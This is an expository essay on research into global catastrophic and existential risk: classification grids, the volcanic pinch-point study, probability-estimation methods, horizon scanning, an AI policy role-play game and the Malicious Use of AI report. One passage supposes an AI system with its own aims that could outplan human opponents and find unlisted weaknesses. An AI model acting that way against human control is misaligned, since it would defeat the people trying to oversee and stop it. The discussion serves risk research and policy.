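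The paper gives the example of a large asteroid. People have no way to deflect it, the impact raises dust that travels around the world, and the dust blocks sunlight long enough to ruin the global food supply. This description shows several points where people could intervene. Engineers could find a way to deflect the asteroid, and food producers could learn to make food without sunlight.

### Systems, spread and failure

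A critical system is any system or process that, if disturbed beyond a certain limit, could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive "in its current form". Because of that last phrase, the definition covers much more than extinction. If modern agriculture failed, for example, some people would survive, but far fewer than eight billion.

Avin and colleagues sort critical systems into seven groups, and the higher groups rely on the lower ones. The lowest group is the physical systems that make life possible, followed by biogeochemical systems such as the carbon and water cycles. The next three groups are the systems of living bodies, at the level of the cell, the organ and the whole organism. Ecological systems are above those, and sociotechnological systems are at the top.

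The failure of a lower-level system kills people directly, since nobody can live without working cells. People might survive the loss of a higher-level system, but food supply and health care keep the population at its present size and help it recover from shocks. A long failure of water and electricity supplies, or the unrest that followed, could do more harm than the event that caused the failure.

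The second part of the description covers how harm spreads, since a failed harvest in one region falls far short of a global catastrophe. Harm can spread through natural processes that work on a global scale, such as winds and ocean currents, or through human networks, such as air travel and the internet. It can also spread through replicators, which are things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms, and ideas that encourage people to pass them on.

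The most dangerous cases often combine more than one way of spreading. A virus that kills several species of fish would spread much faster in an ocean current, and a human virus spreads faster through airports. A computer worm could shut down power stations and mines on several continents within hours. Instructions for making a pathogen at home increase the number of places where an outbreak could begin, even though they do no damage by themselves.

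The third part deals with human failures of prevention, which can occur in individuals, between individuals, within institutions, and beyond any single institution. If a virus escapes from a laboratory, for example, a technician may have misjudged the danger, and colleagues who noticed may have kept quiet. The laboratory may have had too few staff, and there may have been no outside body enforcing the rules.

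Avin and colleagues use the Fukushima nuclear accident as a real, though local, example. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it, and people moved between the industry and its regulator. An account that covered only the earthquake and tsunami would omit these ties, which a government could have changed more easily than any other part of the accident.

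### What a list of hazards leaves out

A list of hazards, such as "asteroid, virus, AI", is easier to draw up and to remember. But it sorts dangers by how they start, and dangers that start differently can do the same damage. Avin and colleagues drew a grid with critical systems along one side and ways of spreading along the other. They then placed eight scenarios in it:

- an asteroid impact
- a volcanic super-eruption
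- a natural pandemic
- the collapse of ecosystems
- nuclear war
- an engineered pathogen
- AI used as a weapon
- a "termination shock", the rapid warming that would follow if people cooled the planet artificially and then suddenly stopped.

An asteroid impact, a super-eruption and nuclear war occupy some of the same squares in the grid because all three could darken the sky and cause mass starvation. Avin and colleagues concluded that ways of producing food under a dark sky may deserve a higher priority than it first appears. A second grid classifies six remedies in the same way, including nuclear disarmament, stronger digital systems and food production without photosynthesis. Comparing the two grids shows which remedies would help against several dangers and which weaknesses none of the six would address.

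Avin and colleagues suggested two other uses for the classification. Because the categories roughly follow academic subjects, a government facing an unfamiliar threat could use them to work out which experts to call. Researchers could also look for combinations of system and spread that nobody had studied. They warned that even an exhaustive search could not rule out "black swans", events that nobody foresaw.

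The published grid departs less from hazard lists than the theory behind it does. Its contents came from a list of eight familiar scenarios. It also leaves out the third part, failures of prevention, because adding them would split each scenario into many smaller ones. A pandemic that began because governments spent too little on monitoring animal disease calls for a different remedy from one that began in a laboratory, but both would appear in the grid as a natural pandemic. Avin and colleagues acknowledged the problem and hoped that experts would fill in the missing part together.

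### Boring apocalypses

A second paper from the 2016 conference went further. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argued that researchers had concentrated on spectacular hazards and neglected slower, more tangled ways for civilisation to fail. They wrote the relationship as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The formula has no units, so nobody can calculate a risk with it, but multiplying the terms shows that risk depends on all of them. An earthquake in an empty desert is no risk to anybody, because exposure is zero. A modest hazard can produce a large risk if the other two terms are large enough.

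Liu and colleagues classify vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are "ontological", meaning that they come with being human, such as the constant need for food, water and air. Others are "passive", meaning that they exist only because nobody has acted. The world has no working defence against asteroids, for instance, and little provision for growing food under a dark sky. Liu and colleagues also count public ridicule of disaster scenarios as a passive vulnerability, citing "Terminator headlines".

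"Active" vulnerabilities come from things people do without enough care. Farmers worldwide grow the same few staple crops, so one crop disease could affect them all. Engineers built centralised electricity grids that a solar flare could knock out. "Intended" vulnerabilities are those somebody keeps on purpose. An intelligence service may find a flaw in the software that runs power stations and leave it unrepaired, hoping to use it against a rival. Countries that keep missiles ready to launch on warning accept some chance of accidental war because they think readiness deters attack.

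The passive, active and intended kinds of vulnerability correspond to omission, negligence and intention in law. This is useful because lawyers and officials already have ways of dealing with all three, whereas regulators can do little about a vulnerability such as the human need for air.

Liu and colleagues also worried about remedies that are too easy. A government that pays for more vaccine factories may think it has dealt with pandemics and do nothing about public distrust of its health officials. The factories would still be worth having, but many people might refuse the vaccine.

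The paper's weakness is its breadth. Its examples of vulnerability include greeting customs that involve physical contact, which do spread disease. But if shaking hands contributes to existential risk, so does almost any human habit, and researchers still have to decide where to start. Liu and colleagues suggest that the boring routes to catastrophe may be more likely than the spectacular ones, but they do not estimate the probability of either. They make a good case that the boring routes exist and that researchers had neglected them, but not that most of the danger lies in them.

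### Risk from the system as a whole

A later paper by the centre's researchers, *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025), proposes speaking of global catastrophic risk in the singular, as one overall danger with many contributors. Listing separate "risks", it argues, tends to treat each hazard as if it were the whole problem. Its rough benchmark for a catastrophe is the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

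Their account has four parts: hazards, amplification, vulnerability and latent risk. They stress that most of the worrying hazards come from inside human society because, unlike an asteroid, they benefit somebody. Companies profit from selling fossil fuels, and governments believe that nuclear weapons protect them.

Amplification is the process by which a hazard causes far more damage than its direct impact. Arnscheidt and colleagues picture the world as a ball resting in a valley. After a small push, the ball rolls back to the bottom, but a large enough push sends it over the ridge, and it keeps rolling down the other side by itself. A smaller push is enough if the valley is shallow, so shallowness represents one form of vulnerability.

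They think three long-term trends have made the world more vulnerable: closer connections between countries, less variety in things like crops and suppliers, and greater dependence on technology that no single person understands. They borrow a thought experiment to explain the first. If a hundred ladders leaning against a wall are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all will. In the same way, international trade lets a country with a bad harvest buy food elsewhere, but it also allows a large enough failure to reach everybody.

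Latent risk does no harm until circumstances change. The termination shock is one example, since it would threaten nobody until something such as a war interrupted the cooling. Another is that people have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, so the survivors of a collapse might be unable to industrialise again. That could make a collapse permanent, which matters to the difference between Bostrom's definition and the centre's.

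Connection protects people from frequent small shocks but endangers them in rare large ones, and Arnscheidt and colleagues have no way to measure one effect against the other. They also concede that talk of a "global system" can hide the fact that some companies and governments create far more of the danger than others. *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Beard, Holt and colleagues, also examines the indirect effects of climate change.

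### A moderate eruption in the wrong place

The centre's clearest application of these ideas is a study of volcanoes. Volcanologists rank eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, which goes up to 8. Each step near the top means roughly ten times as much ejected material. Research on global catastrophe had concentrated on eruptions of 7 and 8, such as Tambora in 1815, which cooled the planet and ruined harvests across Europe. *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2021, Nature Communications) argues that eruptions from 3 to 6 also deserve attention because so much essential infrastructure now lies close to volcanoes.

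The paper begins with two real eruptions. Pinatubo in the Philippines reached 6 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index in 1991 and cost about $374 million, or $740 million in 2021 money. Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland reached only 4 in 2010 and was about a hundred times smaller. But its ash drifted over Europe and closed the airspace, which cost the world economy $5 billion, nearly seven times Pinatubo's inflation-adjusted cost.

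Mani and colleagues identify seven "pinch points" where volcanoes and important infrastructure lie close together.

| Pinch point | Volcanoes | What an eruption could disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Tatun group | Advanced chip factories and the Port of Taipei |
| China–North Korea border | Paektu | Flights from Seoul to Osaka and Tokyo; shipping in the Sea of Japan |
| Luzon Strait | Pinatubo, Mayon, Taal and others | At least 17 undersea cables; shipping |
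| Strait of Malacca | Merapi, Sinabung, Toba | A shipping route for 40 per cent of global trade; busy airspace |
| Mediterranean | Vesuvius, Santorini, Campi Flegrei | Undersea cables, ports and the Suez Canal |
| North Atlantic | Katla, Hekla, Grímsvötn | Flights between London and New York |
| Pacific Northwest | Rainier, Baker, Glacier Peak | Airports and seaports around Seattle |

Taiwan shows how the damage could build up. The Tatun volcanoes stand on the edge of Taipei, and recent evidence suggests they are still active. An eruption could bury the area in ash, close the port and the roads, and cut power to factories owned by TSMC, which in 2021 made over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Car and computer makers on other continents would run short of chips, and financial markets would suffer in turn.

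In the 2018 classification, the critical systems are electricity and transport, and the harm spreads through trade. Prevention failed years before the eruption, when companies and governments let so much production gather in one place because it was efficient.

A researcher who ranked volcanoes by the size of their likely eruptions would put super-eruptions, which nobody can prevent, at the top. Tatun would rank low and look like a problem for Taiwan alone. It would get more attention from a researcher who started with the factories and cables whose loss would most harm the world, because it is near one of them. More can also be done to limit the harm from Tatun than from a super-eruption. Chip makers could build plants elsewhere and their customers could hold larger stocks, which would also help if an earthquake or a war cut off supply.

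An earthquake has already disrupted one of the seven places. In 2006 a shock off Taiwan set off undersea landslides that cut nine cables in the Luzon Strait. Hong Kong lost up to 80 per cent of its communications capacity, and eleven ships took 49 days to restore the cables. The cables proved as fragile as Mani and colleagues fear, but the region got through weeks of disruption without anything resembling collapse.

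The study is less convincing about the size of the harm. Mani and colleagues cite modelling in which an eruption rated 6 at Merapi costs the world $2.51 trillion in lost output over five years, and one at Rainier costs $7.63 trillion. Both figures are below the $10 trillion threshold that Bostrom and Ćirković set for a global catastrophe, even though these eruptions are at the top of the "moderate" range. The Eyjafjallajökull eruption cost one two-thousandth of the threshold. The Merapi figure counts only disrupted flights, so the full cost could be much higher. But the study doesn't explain how a chip shortage could cause harm on the scale of the 800 million deaths that Mani and other researchers took as a benchmark in 2025.

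CSER's announcement of the paper quoted Mani as saying that smaller eruptions are "the more probable scenarios". Smaller eruptions are certainly more common, but whether they are more likely to lead to a global catastrophe depends on every later step between eruption and catastrophe, and the study gives no probabilities for those steps. It does establish that the size of an eruption is a poor guide to the damage it causes.

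### Three layers of defence at Oxford

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg asked more narrowly what has to go wrong for everybody to die. They described three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing the last survivors or permanently preventing their recovery.

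Extinction requires all three layers of defence to fail, so its probability is found by multiplying their chances of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a type of catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening this century, a 20 per cent chance of then becoming global, and a 5 per cent chance of then killing everybody. The chance of extinction is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent. Halving any of the three numbers halves the result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to spend substantial amounts on every layer, which makes sense if the first improvements to each are the cheapest.

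Halving the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction would make extinction half as likely, but global catastrophes would be just as common, and billions of people could still die in them. Prevention and response therefore matter more under the centre's definition, which includes collapse, than under one that counts only extinction.

The Oxford scheme also sorts risks by the people who cause them. When a few people cause the harm, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the risk "unseen" if they did not foresee it, "accident" if they foresaw it but did not want it, and "malicious" if they intended it. They make similar distinctions for harm that needs many people, such as pollution or war. A terrorist group's engineered virus would be a malicious risk, while the same virus escaping from a laboratory would be an accident risk. Both would infect people and spread through airports in the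 same way, so the 2018 grid would barely separate them, but preventing them requires quite different work.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that their scheme and the Cambridge one complement each other. They count 45 critical systems in the 2018 paper and recommend its scheme for finding weak points that many dangers share. They also credit it with addressing why governments often fail to adopt policies that would work, a question their own scheme omits. Sandberg, one of the Oxford group, later co-wrote the 2025 paper with the Cambridge centre's researchers.

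### Missing probabilities and intelligent enemies

One objection to the 2018 classification is that it contains no probabilities. The colour of a square in the grid depends only on how many scenarios fall in it, and three or more make it red. A red square might contain three scenarios, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this century, while a pale pink square contains a single scenario with a 1 in 100 chance. A disaster from the pale square would be about 33 times as likely, but a reader would naturally look at the red one first. Some critical systems also overlap, as Avin and colleagues say of ocean acidity and the carbon cycle, so one disaster can count towards several squares.

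Avin and colleagues accept that a remedy does not deserve priority just because it would help against several dangers. They recommend a fuller analysis that also considers its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each danger. But probabilities for events without precedent are very uncertain, whichever method produces them. Arnscheidt and colleagues add that the world is so complex that researchers may not even know all the possible outcomes.

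These replies support using the grid to find things worth studying. They give much weaker support for the first use that Avin and colleagues proposed, which was setting priorities for reducing risk. A government choosing between food reserves and asteroid defence needs at least a crude judgement about probability, which the grid cannot provide.

Unlike a volcano, an intelligent enemy such as a terrorist might look for the weakest cable. Protecting one power station from an eruption leaves the others no more exposed, but protecting it from an attacker may lead the attacker to choose another. An AI system much more capable than the people opposing it might find weaknesses that nobody had listed. Reducing vulnerability would then do little good, and the best hope would be to avoid building such a system at all.

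Liu and colleagues make a similar concession, that vulnerability and exposure matter little for a few extremely powerful hazards, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth's surroundings. They do not include AI among these hazards. Their table lists an AI system with the wrong goals as a vulnerability that people maintain on purpose, alongside missiles on alert. This placement is odd, since hardly anybody wants such a system, and it suggests that they did not design their categories for a hazard with its own aims.

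Their better answer is that AI could cause a catastrophe without being close to all-powerful. AI surveillance might reveal where a country hides its nuclear missiles, and a government that feared losing them might be quicker to launch. Job losses and automated propaganda might leave countries too distrustful to cooperate against other threats. In these cases the damage depends heavily on how governments and societies respond, so studying their weaknesses is useful.

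Reducing vulnerability also helps against human attackers and AI systems of limited ability. An electricity grid built in separate sections can contain a computer worm whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The Oxford scheme has the advantage of treating malicious risk as a separate category, which directs attention to the attacker. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that restricting access to dangerous information could stop many malicious groups, whichever system they meant to attack. The case for reducing vulnerability weakens as attackers become more capable, and defence against an AI system that could outplan all its opponents would depend almost entirely on prevention.

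## Methods for studying events that have never happened

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can work out its probability by counting past cases, as insurers can with the thousands of house fires that happen every year. Every method of estimating that probability has to use something else.

A short record can mislead people even about events that recur. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, give the example of an asteroid impact with a probability of 0.004 a year, or about once in 250 years. The chance of a century without an impact is about 67 per cent (0.996^100), so researchers with a hundred years of data would probably find none and might set the risk too low. Extinction is harder to study because it would leave nobody to record it. However dangerous the past was, anyone looking back on it must belong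 to a species that survived. Researchers call this gap in the evidence the "anthropic shadow".

### Ten ways to estimate a probability

Beard and colleagues surveyed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard in a paper that first appeared in the journal Futures in 2020. They sorted the methods into ten groups and rated each group from "very low" to "high" on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the available evidence, and uncertainty is how well it deals with what nobody knows. Accessibility is how easily a small research group could use the method, and utility is how much the results help people make and explain policy.

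| Method | What replaces the missing record | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract argument | Humanity's place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Smaller or earlier events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Ways the parts of a system can fail | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Failures of parts, and their effects on each other | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
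| Adapted large models | Existing models of climate, disease or orbits | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | The average of many judgements | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinion | Judgements, with more weight for better judges | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Judgements improved by training or discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
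| Prediction markets | Prices at which people bet on outcomes | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The best-known abstract argument is the doomsday argument. One version treats the present as a random moment in the whole of human history. There is a 2.5 per cent chance that such a moment falls in the last 2.5 per cent of that history, in which case the future is at most one thirty-ninth as long as the past. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, this gives humanity a 2.5 per cent chance of dying out within about 5,100 years. Another version puts the chance of extinction in the next century alone at 20 per cent. Neither calculation uses any information about weapons, viruses or the climate. Beard and colleagues think such arguments might still provide a first guess, which researchers could then correct with evidence.

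Simple models begin with events that have happened. Researchers may, for example, multiply together the chances of each step on the way to a disaster. For a pandemic started by flu research, the steps are an infection in the laboratory and a failure to contain it. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who wanted a moratorium on such experiments, used this model, and so did Ron Fouchier, who had carried out some of them. Each side's estimate supported its own position, and the estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million because the two sides disagreed about what the historical data implied for each step.

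Engineers use fault trees to work backwards from a disaster to the failures that could cause it. Suppose two safeguards must both fail for a disaster to happen, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. But if both safeguards run on the same electricity supply, one power cut could disable them together, and the chance could be almost as high as 1 in 100. A Bayesian network can include this connection because it records how the probability of each event changes when others occur. Beard and colleagues thought Bayesian networks very promising, but found that nobody had yet used one to study existential risk directly.

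Adapted large models scored best on every criterion except accessibility. Climate scientists and epidemiologists seldom design their models for catastrophes, so a catastrophic result may reflect a real danger or a fault in the model. Only a specialist can tell which, and most of these specialists work outside the field of existential risk.

Opinion was the most common substitute for evidence, forming at least part of the basis for 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI. Beard and colleagues listed Rees's *Our Final Century* among the examples of opinions given "without reference to clear reasoning", although Beard, the survey's lead author, works at the centre Rees helped to found.

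Averaging many opinions can cancel out individual errors, but a survey's author could honestly publish different results from the same answers, depending on the order of the calculation. In an invented example, three experts estimate the chance that superintelligent AI will appear, and the chance that it would then kill everybody. Their answers are 90 and 1 per cent, 50 and 50 per cent, and 10 and 90 per cent. The median answer to each question is 50 per cent, and multiplying the two medians gives a 25 per cent risk of extinction. Multiplying each expert's own answers first gives 0.9, 25 and 9 per cent, with a median of 9 per cent.

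A prediction market on human extinction could not pay the people who bet correctly that it would happen. Beard and colleagues suggest running markets on related events instead, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon.

Beard and colleagues found that no method was clearly best, since each rated low or very low on at least one criterion, but they recommended much wider use of structured elicitation. Their sharpest criticism was that researchers in the field kept repeating poor estimates when better ones existed. The ratings deserve some caution, because Beard and colleagues relied on their own judgement and called the assessment informal.

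### When a number is worth having

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States, replied to the survey in the same journal in 2020. According to the summary he wrote for GCRI, as the institute is known, estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires two separate pieces of work:

Probability of catastrophe = probability of the event × probability that the event is severe enough to count

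A historian of the Cold War might help estimate the chance of a nuclear war, but would be much less help in judging whether the survivors could keep farming. The chance that a war would lead to catastrophe also depends on the threshold for catastrophe, which Beard and colleagues had set at the collapse of civilisation rather than at extinction.

Baum also pointed out that, in their ratings, the methods that gave the best results were generally the hardest to use. The table supports this, with the main exception of weighted opinion, which is hard to use and does not give very good results.

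Finally, he argued that people often don't need the number. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Baum added that decision-makers often ignore such figures and may learn more from the analysis behind them. This is true, but few actions have no downside, and a government with a limited budget still has to choose between remedies.

In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that more rigorous methods tend to be less accessible, but argued that the field could easily improve on both counts. Both can be true because switching from opinion to a Bayesian network takes time and skill, whereas an expert who gives an opinion can explain the reasoning and its uncertainty in a few extra sentences. They had already praised the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in the survey for reporting likelihood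 separately from confidence in that judgement. They also replied that a term like "existential catastrophe" can involve a value judgement, which no improvement in the mathematics would settle.

### Asking experts more carefully

Structured expert elicitation is any procedure that tries to get better judgements from experts than simply asking them would. RAND, an American research organisation, developed the most famous version, the Delphi technique, in the 1950s. Experts answer a set of questions, and a facilitator sends round an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons. Anyone with an extreme answer has to justify it. The experts then answer again, ideally moving towards the truth as they learn from each other.

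Participants might also move towards each other's estimates because agreement is comfortable. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate"), which existential risk researchers helped to develop, is designed to avoid this. Participants argue face to face about their differences, then submit their final estimates privately, without having to reach a consensus.

The evidence that structure helps comes mainly from questions with known answers. Roger Cooke's method starts by testing experts on such questions and gives more weight to those who do well. Several studies have found that it predicts better than a simple average. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked more than 2,000 people to forecast world events. It measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an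 event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49. The best forecasters beat subject experts and professional intelligence analysts. Working in teams made people more accurate, and another study found that even an hour's training in probability helped.

The best forecasters did much worse on questions more than 12 months ahead, and existential risk is usually a matter of decades. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a forecast of extinction, and for this reason Beard and colleagues gave Cooke's method and others like it poor ratings, despite the methods' good record elsewhere. The case for using structured elicitation on extinction is therefore an extrapolation from easier questions. The extrapolation is reasonable, because overconfidence and deference to famous colleagues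 presumably persist on harder questions, but nobody has been able to check it.

An unpublished study by the risk researcher David Manheim shows how the procedure can help. He asked infectious disease experts how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people, and at first they disputed that it could ever happen. Manheim told them about other natural events that could be catastrophic and challenged them to name a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. He then asked what properties such a disease would need. The experts reached a fair degree of agreement, except for one who still thought it impossible but now explained why, arguing that public health authorities would always respond well enough to stop it.

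That reason is useful because other people can examine it, unlike a flat refusal. But a facilitator who presses experts this hard may persuade them to take a risk more seriously than they should. None of the experts would let Manheim quote them, because they feared for their reputations.

### How a horizon scan works

The centre usually does not estimate probabilities in its own exercises with experts. These exercises include horizon scans, which are searches for threats and opportunities that few people have noticed. In its guide to horizon scanning, CSER explains that it mostly limits numbers to estimates of when something might emerge and how urgently it needs more research. The centre has helped run scans on subjects including public health and biological engineering.

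The method came to the centre largely from conservation. Sutherland, the Cambridge zoologist who worked with the centre's first researchers, had adapted Delphi for the purpose in that field. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*. About 25 experts spend several months looking through papers, reports and websites. Each sends the facilitator short summaries of two to five issues that seem new, plausible and potentially important. The facilitator circulates the summaries without names, and everybody scores them anonymously.

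The top-scoring issues go onto a shortlist about twice as long as the final list. Each participant then investigates about five of them, never their own, and looks for evidence on both sides. The facilitator usually gives an issue to people who are not experts in it, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions. At a workshop, the group discusses every shortlisted issue, still without knowing who proposed it, and asks among other things whether it is new or a renamed version of an old concern. Everyone then scores the issues again in private. The conservationists publish the top 15 every year.

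In an invented example, three experts, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each score three issues out of 100. The facilitator then converts each expert's scores into ranks from first to third.

| Issue (invented) | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wheat fungus | 70 (1st) | 65 (1st) | 20 (2nd) | 51.7 | 1.33 |
| Crowded satellite orbits | 60 (2nd) | 60 (2nd) | 95 (1st) | 71.7 | 1.67 |
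| Cheap DNA printers | 50 (3rd) | 40 (3rd) | 10 (3rd) | 33.3 | 3.00 |

Satellites come first by average score, but only because Chloe uses much more of the scale than the others. The fungus comes first by average rank because two of the three experts ranked it first. Ranking keeps one expert's extreme scores from deciding the result, but it also loses information, since Chloe may have had a good reason to give satellites 95.

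She can explain it in the discussion. Suppose someone at the workshop also points out that plant breeders have tracked the fungus for ten years. Ana cuts its score to 40 and Ben cuts it to 45, and no other score changes. All three experts now put satellites first, so their average rank is 1. The fungus falls to 2.33, just ahead of DNA printers at 2.67. If the final list has room for only one issue, the workshop has changed which one is chosen.

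The fungus lost its place because people already knew about it, although it was no less dangerous. A high rank in a horizon scan therefore does not mean that something is especially likely or harmful, and even nuclear war would rank low because it is already well known.

The result of a scan also depends heavily on who takes part. CSER warns that a scan can do "more harm than good" if the organisers ask the wrong people the wrong question and then treat the answers as facts. It recommends including participants from different professions and countries, and suggests secretly asking a few of them to criticise any consensus that starts to form.

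### Playing out the future of AI

A horizon scan can identify a new technology, but it gives little idea of how people would react to the technology or to one another. Researchers can explore those reactions by having people act them out. Shahar Avin, one of the centre's first researchers, wrote the chapter on exploring AI futures in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, a 2024 collection of the centre's work and related research edited by SJ Beard and Tom Hobson. He and his colleagues also created Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI.

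Players act as leaders in governments and AI companies. Each turn, they decide what to research, which policies to adopt and whether to cooperate with their rivals. The facilitators then work out the consequences and move the simulated calendar forward. A player who promised restraint in one turn may have fallen behind a competitor by the next.

Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and two colleagues published a paper in 2024 based on the facilitators' experience of 43 games. Races between the players tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these were hard to keep. The facilitators also noticed that much depended on cybersecurity and that a sudden crisis could change the course of a game.

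The 43 games cannot be treated as a sample for calculating probabilities, because every game depends on what its designers assumed about AI. If the rules allow AI to improve quickly, it can do so in game after game. If 30 of the 43 games had ended in war, that would not make a real war 70 per cent likely. Players also know that nobody will die if they gamble, and they do not answer to voters or shareholders.

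The games are better evidence about how a plan might fail. If players with good intentions keep breaking an agreement because they can't tell whether the others are cheating, negotiators of a real agreement should think hard about inspections. The game gives them a reason to check for the problem, but they would need other evidence to show that it exists outside the game.

### A bibliography that learns

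All these methods work better when people know what others have already found, but relevant research is scattered across dozens of subjects. The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) is the centre's attempt to keep track of it. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024, first published in 2020) describes how it works. Every month, software searches Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe". The search terms also include "doom" and "apocalypse", which probably return a lot of literary criticism. Volunteers read the titles and abstracts and mark each publication as relevant or irrelevant.

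By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications. When one person marked a publication as relevant, roughly one other person marked it as irrelevant. Agreement was highest on biotechnology and no better than average on war and terrorism. Shackelford and colleagues worried that the field might neglect risks that seemed less specific to it.

The researchers used the volunteers' decisions to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The classifier was a neural network that learned which patterns of words in the first 200 words of each abstract went with relevant work. They trained it on 80 per cent of the assessed publications that had abstracts and tested it on the rest.

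They measured the classifier's recall, which is the share of relevant publications it finds, and its precision, which is the share of its selections that are relevant. A lower threshold improves recall but lets in more irrelevant work.

| Setting | Recall | Precision | Selected from 2,758 unread publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 |
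| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 |

With the high-recall setting, a researcher would have to look at fewer than half of the unread publications and would miss about 4 per cent of the relevant ones. Three-quarters of the publications they looked at would be irrelevant. The low-recall setting would save far more time but miss half the relevant work, which is acceptable for a monthly email of suggestions but not for a thorough review. CSER's *Machine Learning*, a page on TERRA's website, gives very similar figures and warns that the classifier will probably perform differently on new publications.

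These percentages are also calculated as if the volunteers' decisions were correct. CSER acknowledges in its guide to TERRA that volunteers were sometimes too generous, especially at first, because they did not want to exclude anything somebody might find useful. The centre has since clarified the criteria and removed some irrelevant publications by hand.

Large language models are an obvious replacement for a small network trained in 2018. CSER says there is some evidence that they could improve precision and recall together, but that it "may be too soon" to adopt them for this purpose. Caution is sensible if a model might miss an important paper without anyone noticing, but the existing classifier can do that too, and the centre could test a newer model against the thousands of human decisions it already has.

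Shackelford and colleagues hoped that TERRA might one day grow into a "Doomsday Database" of evidence on the probability and impact of every kind of risk, but admitted that it was difficult to see how to get there from a bibliography. The database would also need a way to tell good estimates from bad ones, since TERRA's volunteers judge only whether a publication is relevant.

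## AI misuse, verification and computing power

In February 2017, experts on AI, drones, computer security and counterterrorism met in Oxford to work out how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. Like the centre's horizon scans, the workshop looked for threats before many cases had occurred. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the findings along with later research.

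Four of the 26 authors worked at CSER: Shahar Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, SJ Beard and Haydn Belfield. Avin and Miles Brundage, of FHI in Oxford, were the corresponding authors. The names appear in order of contribution and Avin's is second, so the centre clearly did a good share of the work. Other authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

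### Cheaper attacks, and attackers who are harder to trace

Brundage and colleagues considered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. Much of their argument is economic. An attacker usually has to choose between reaching many people and fooling them well. "Spear phishing" is fraud by personalised message, often one that seems to come from a friend or colleague. It works better than a generic scam, but somebody has to research each victim. If AI can do that research for one victim, it can do it for a million at little extra cost.

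Suppose that a personalised message costs a criminal £20 in labour and that one recipient in twenty loses £200. (These figures are invented.) The message brings in £10 on average, so the criminal loses money and leaves people of modest means alone. If software cuts the cost to 10p, the same message makes an average profit of £9.90. Millions more people are then worth defrauding, even though the fraud is no more convincing. More criminals can also attempt it, including some who don't speak the victim's language.

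AI may also make attackers harder to identify, and therefore harder to punish or deter. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry by mixing with the ministry's own robots. Investigators trace it to a shop where somebody paid cash, but get no further. Brundage and colleagues add that distance may make killing easier. Military drone operators still have to watch their targets, and many develop post-traumatic stress. An attacker whose weapon needs no operator would not have to watch the victims at all. This is plausible, though the evidence is about soldiers rather than terrorists.

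The report divides the threats into three classes and looks for people who could step in.

| Threat | What AI might do | Who could step in | Why defence is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Personalise fraud; find software flaws faster | Large email and cloud companies, which protect many users at once | Many computer systems are old and badly maintained |
| Physical | Steer drones and other robots without a pilot | Manufacturers, since one company had about 70 per cent of the consumer drone market | Nets, lasers and radar are expensive, so few places have them |
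| Political | Fake video, target propaganda, watch whole populations | Social media companies | The attacker may be the government |

Brundage and colleagues expected governments and big companies to get good defences first, leaving small firms, poorer countries and individuals exposed. They also thought protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hackers.

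### The forecasts in 2026

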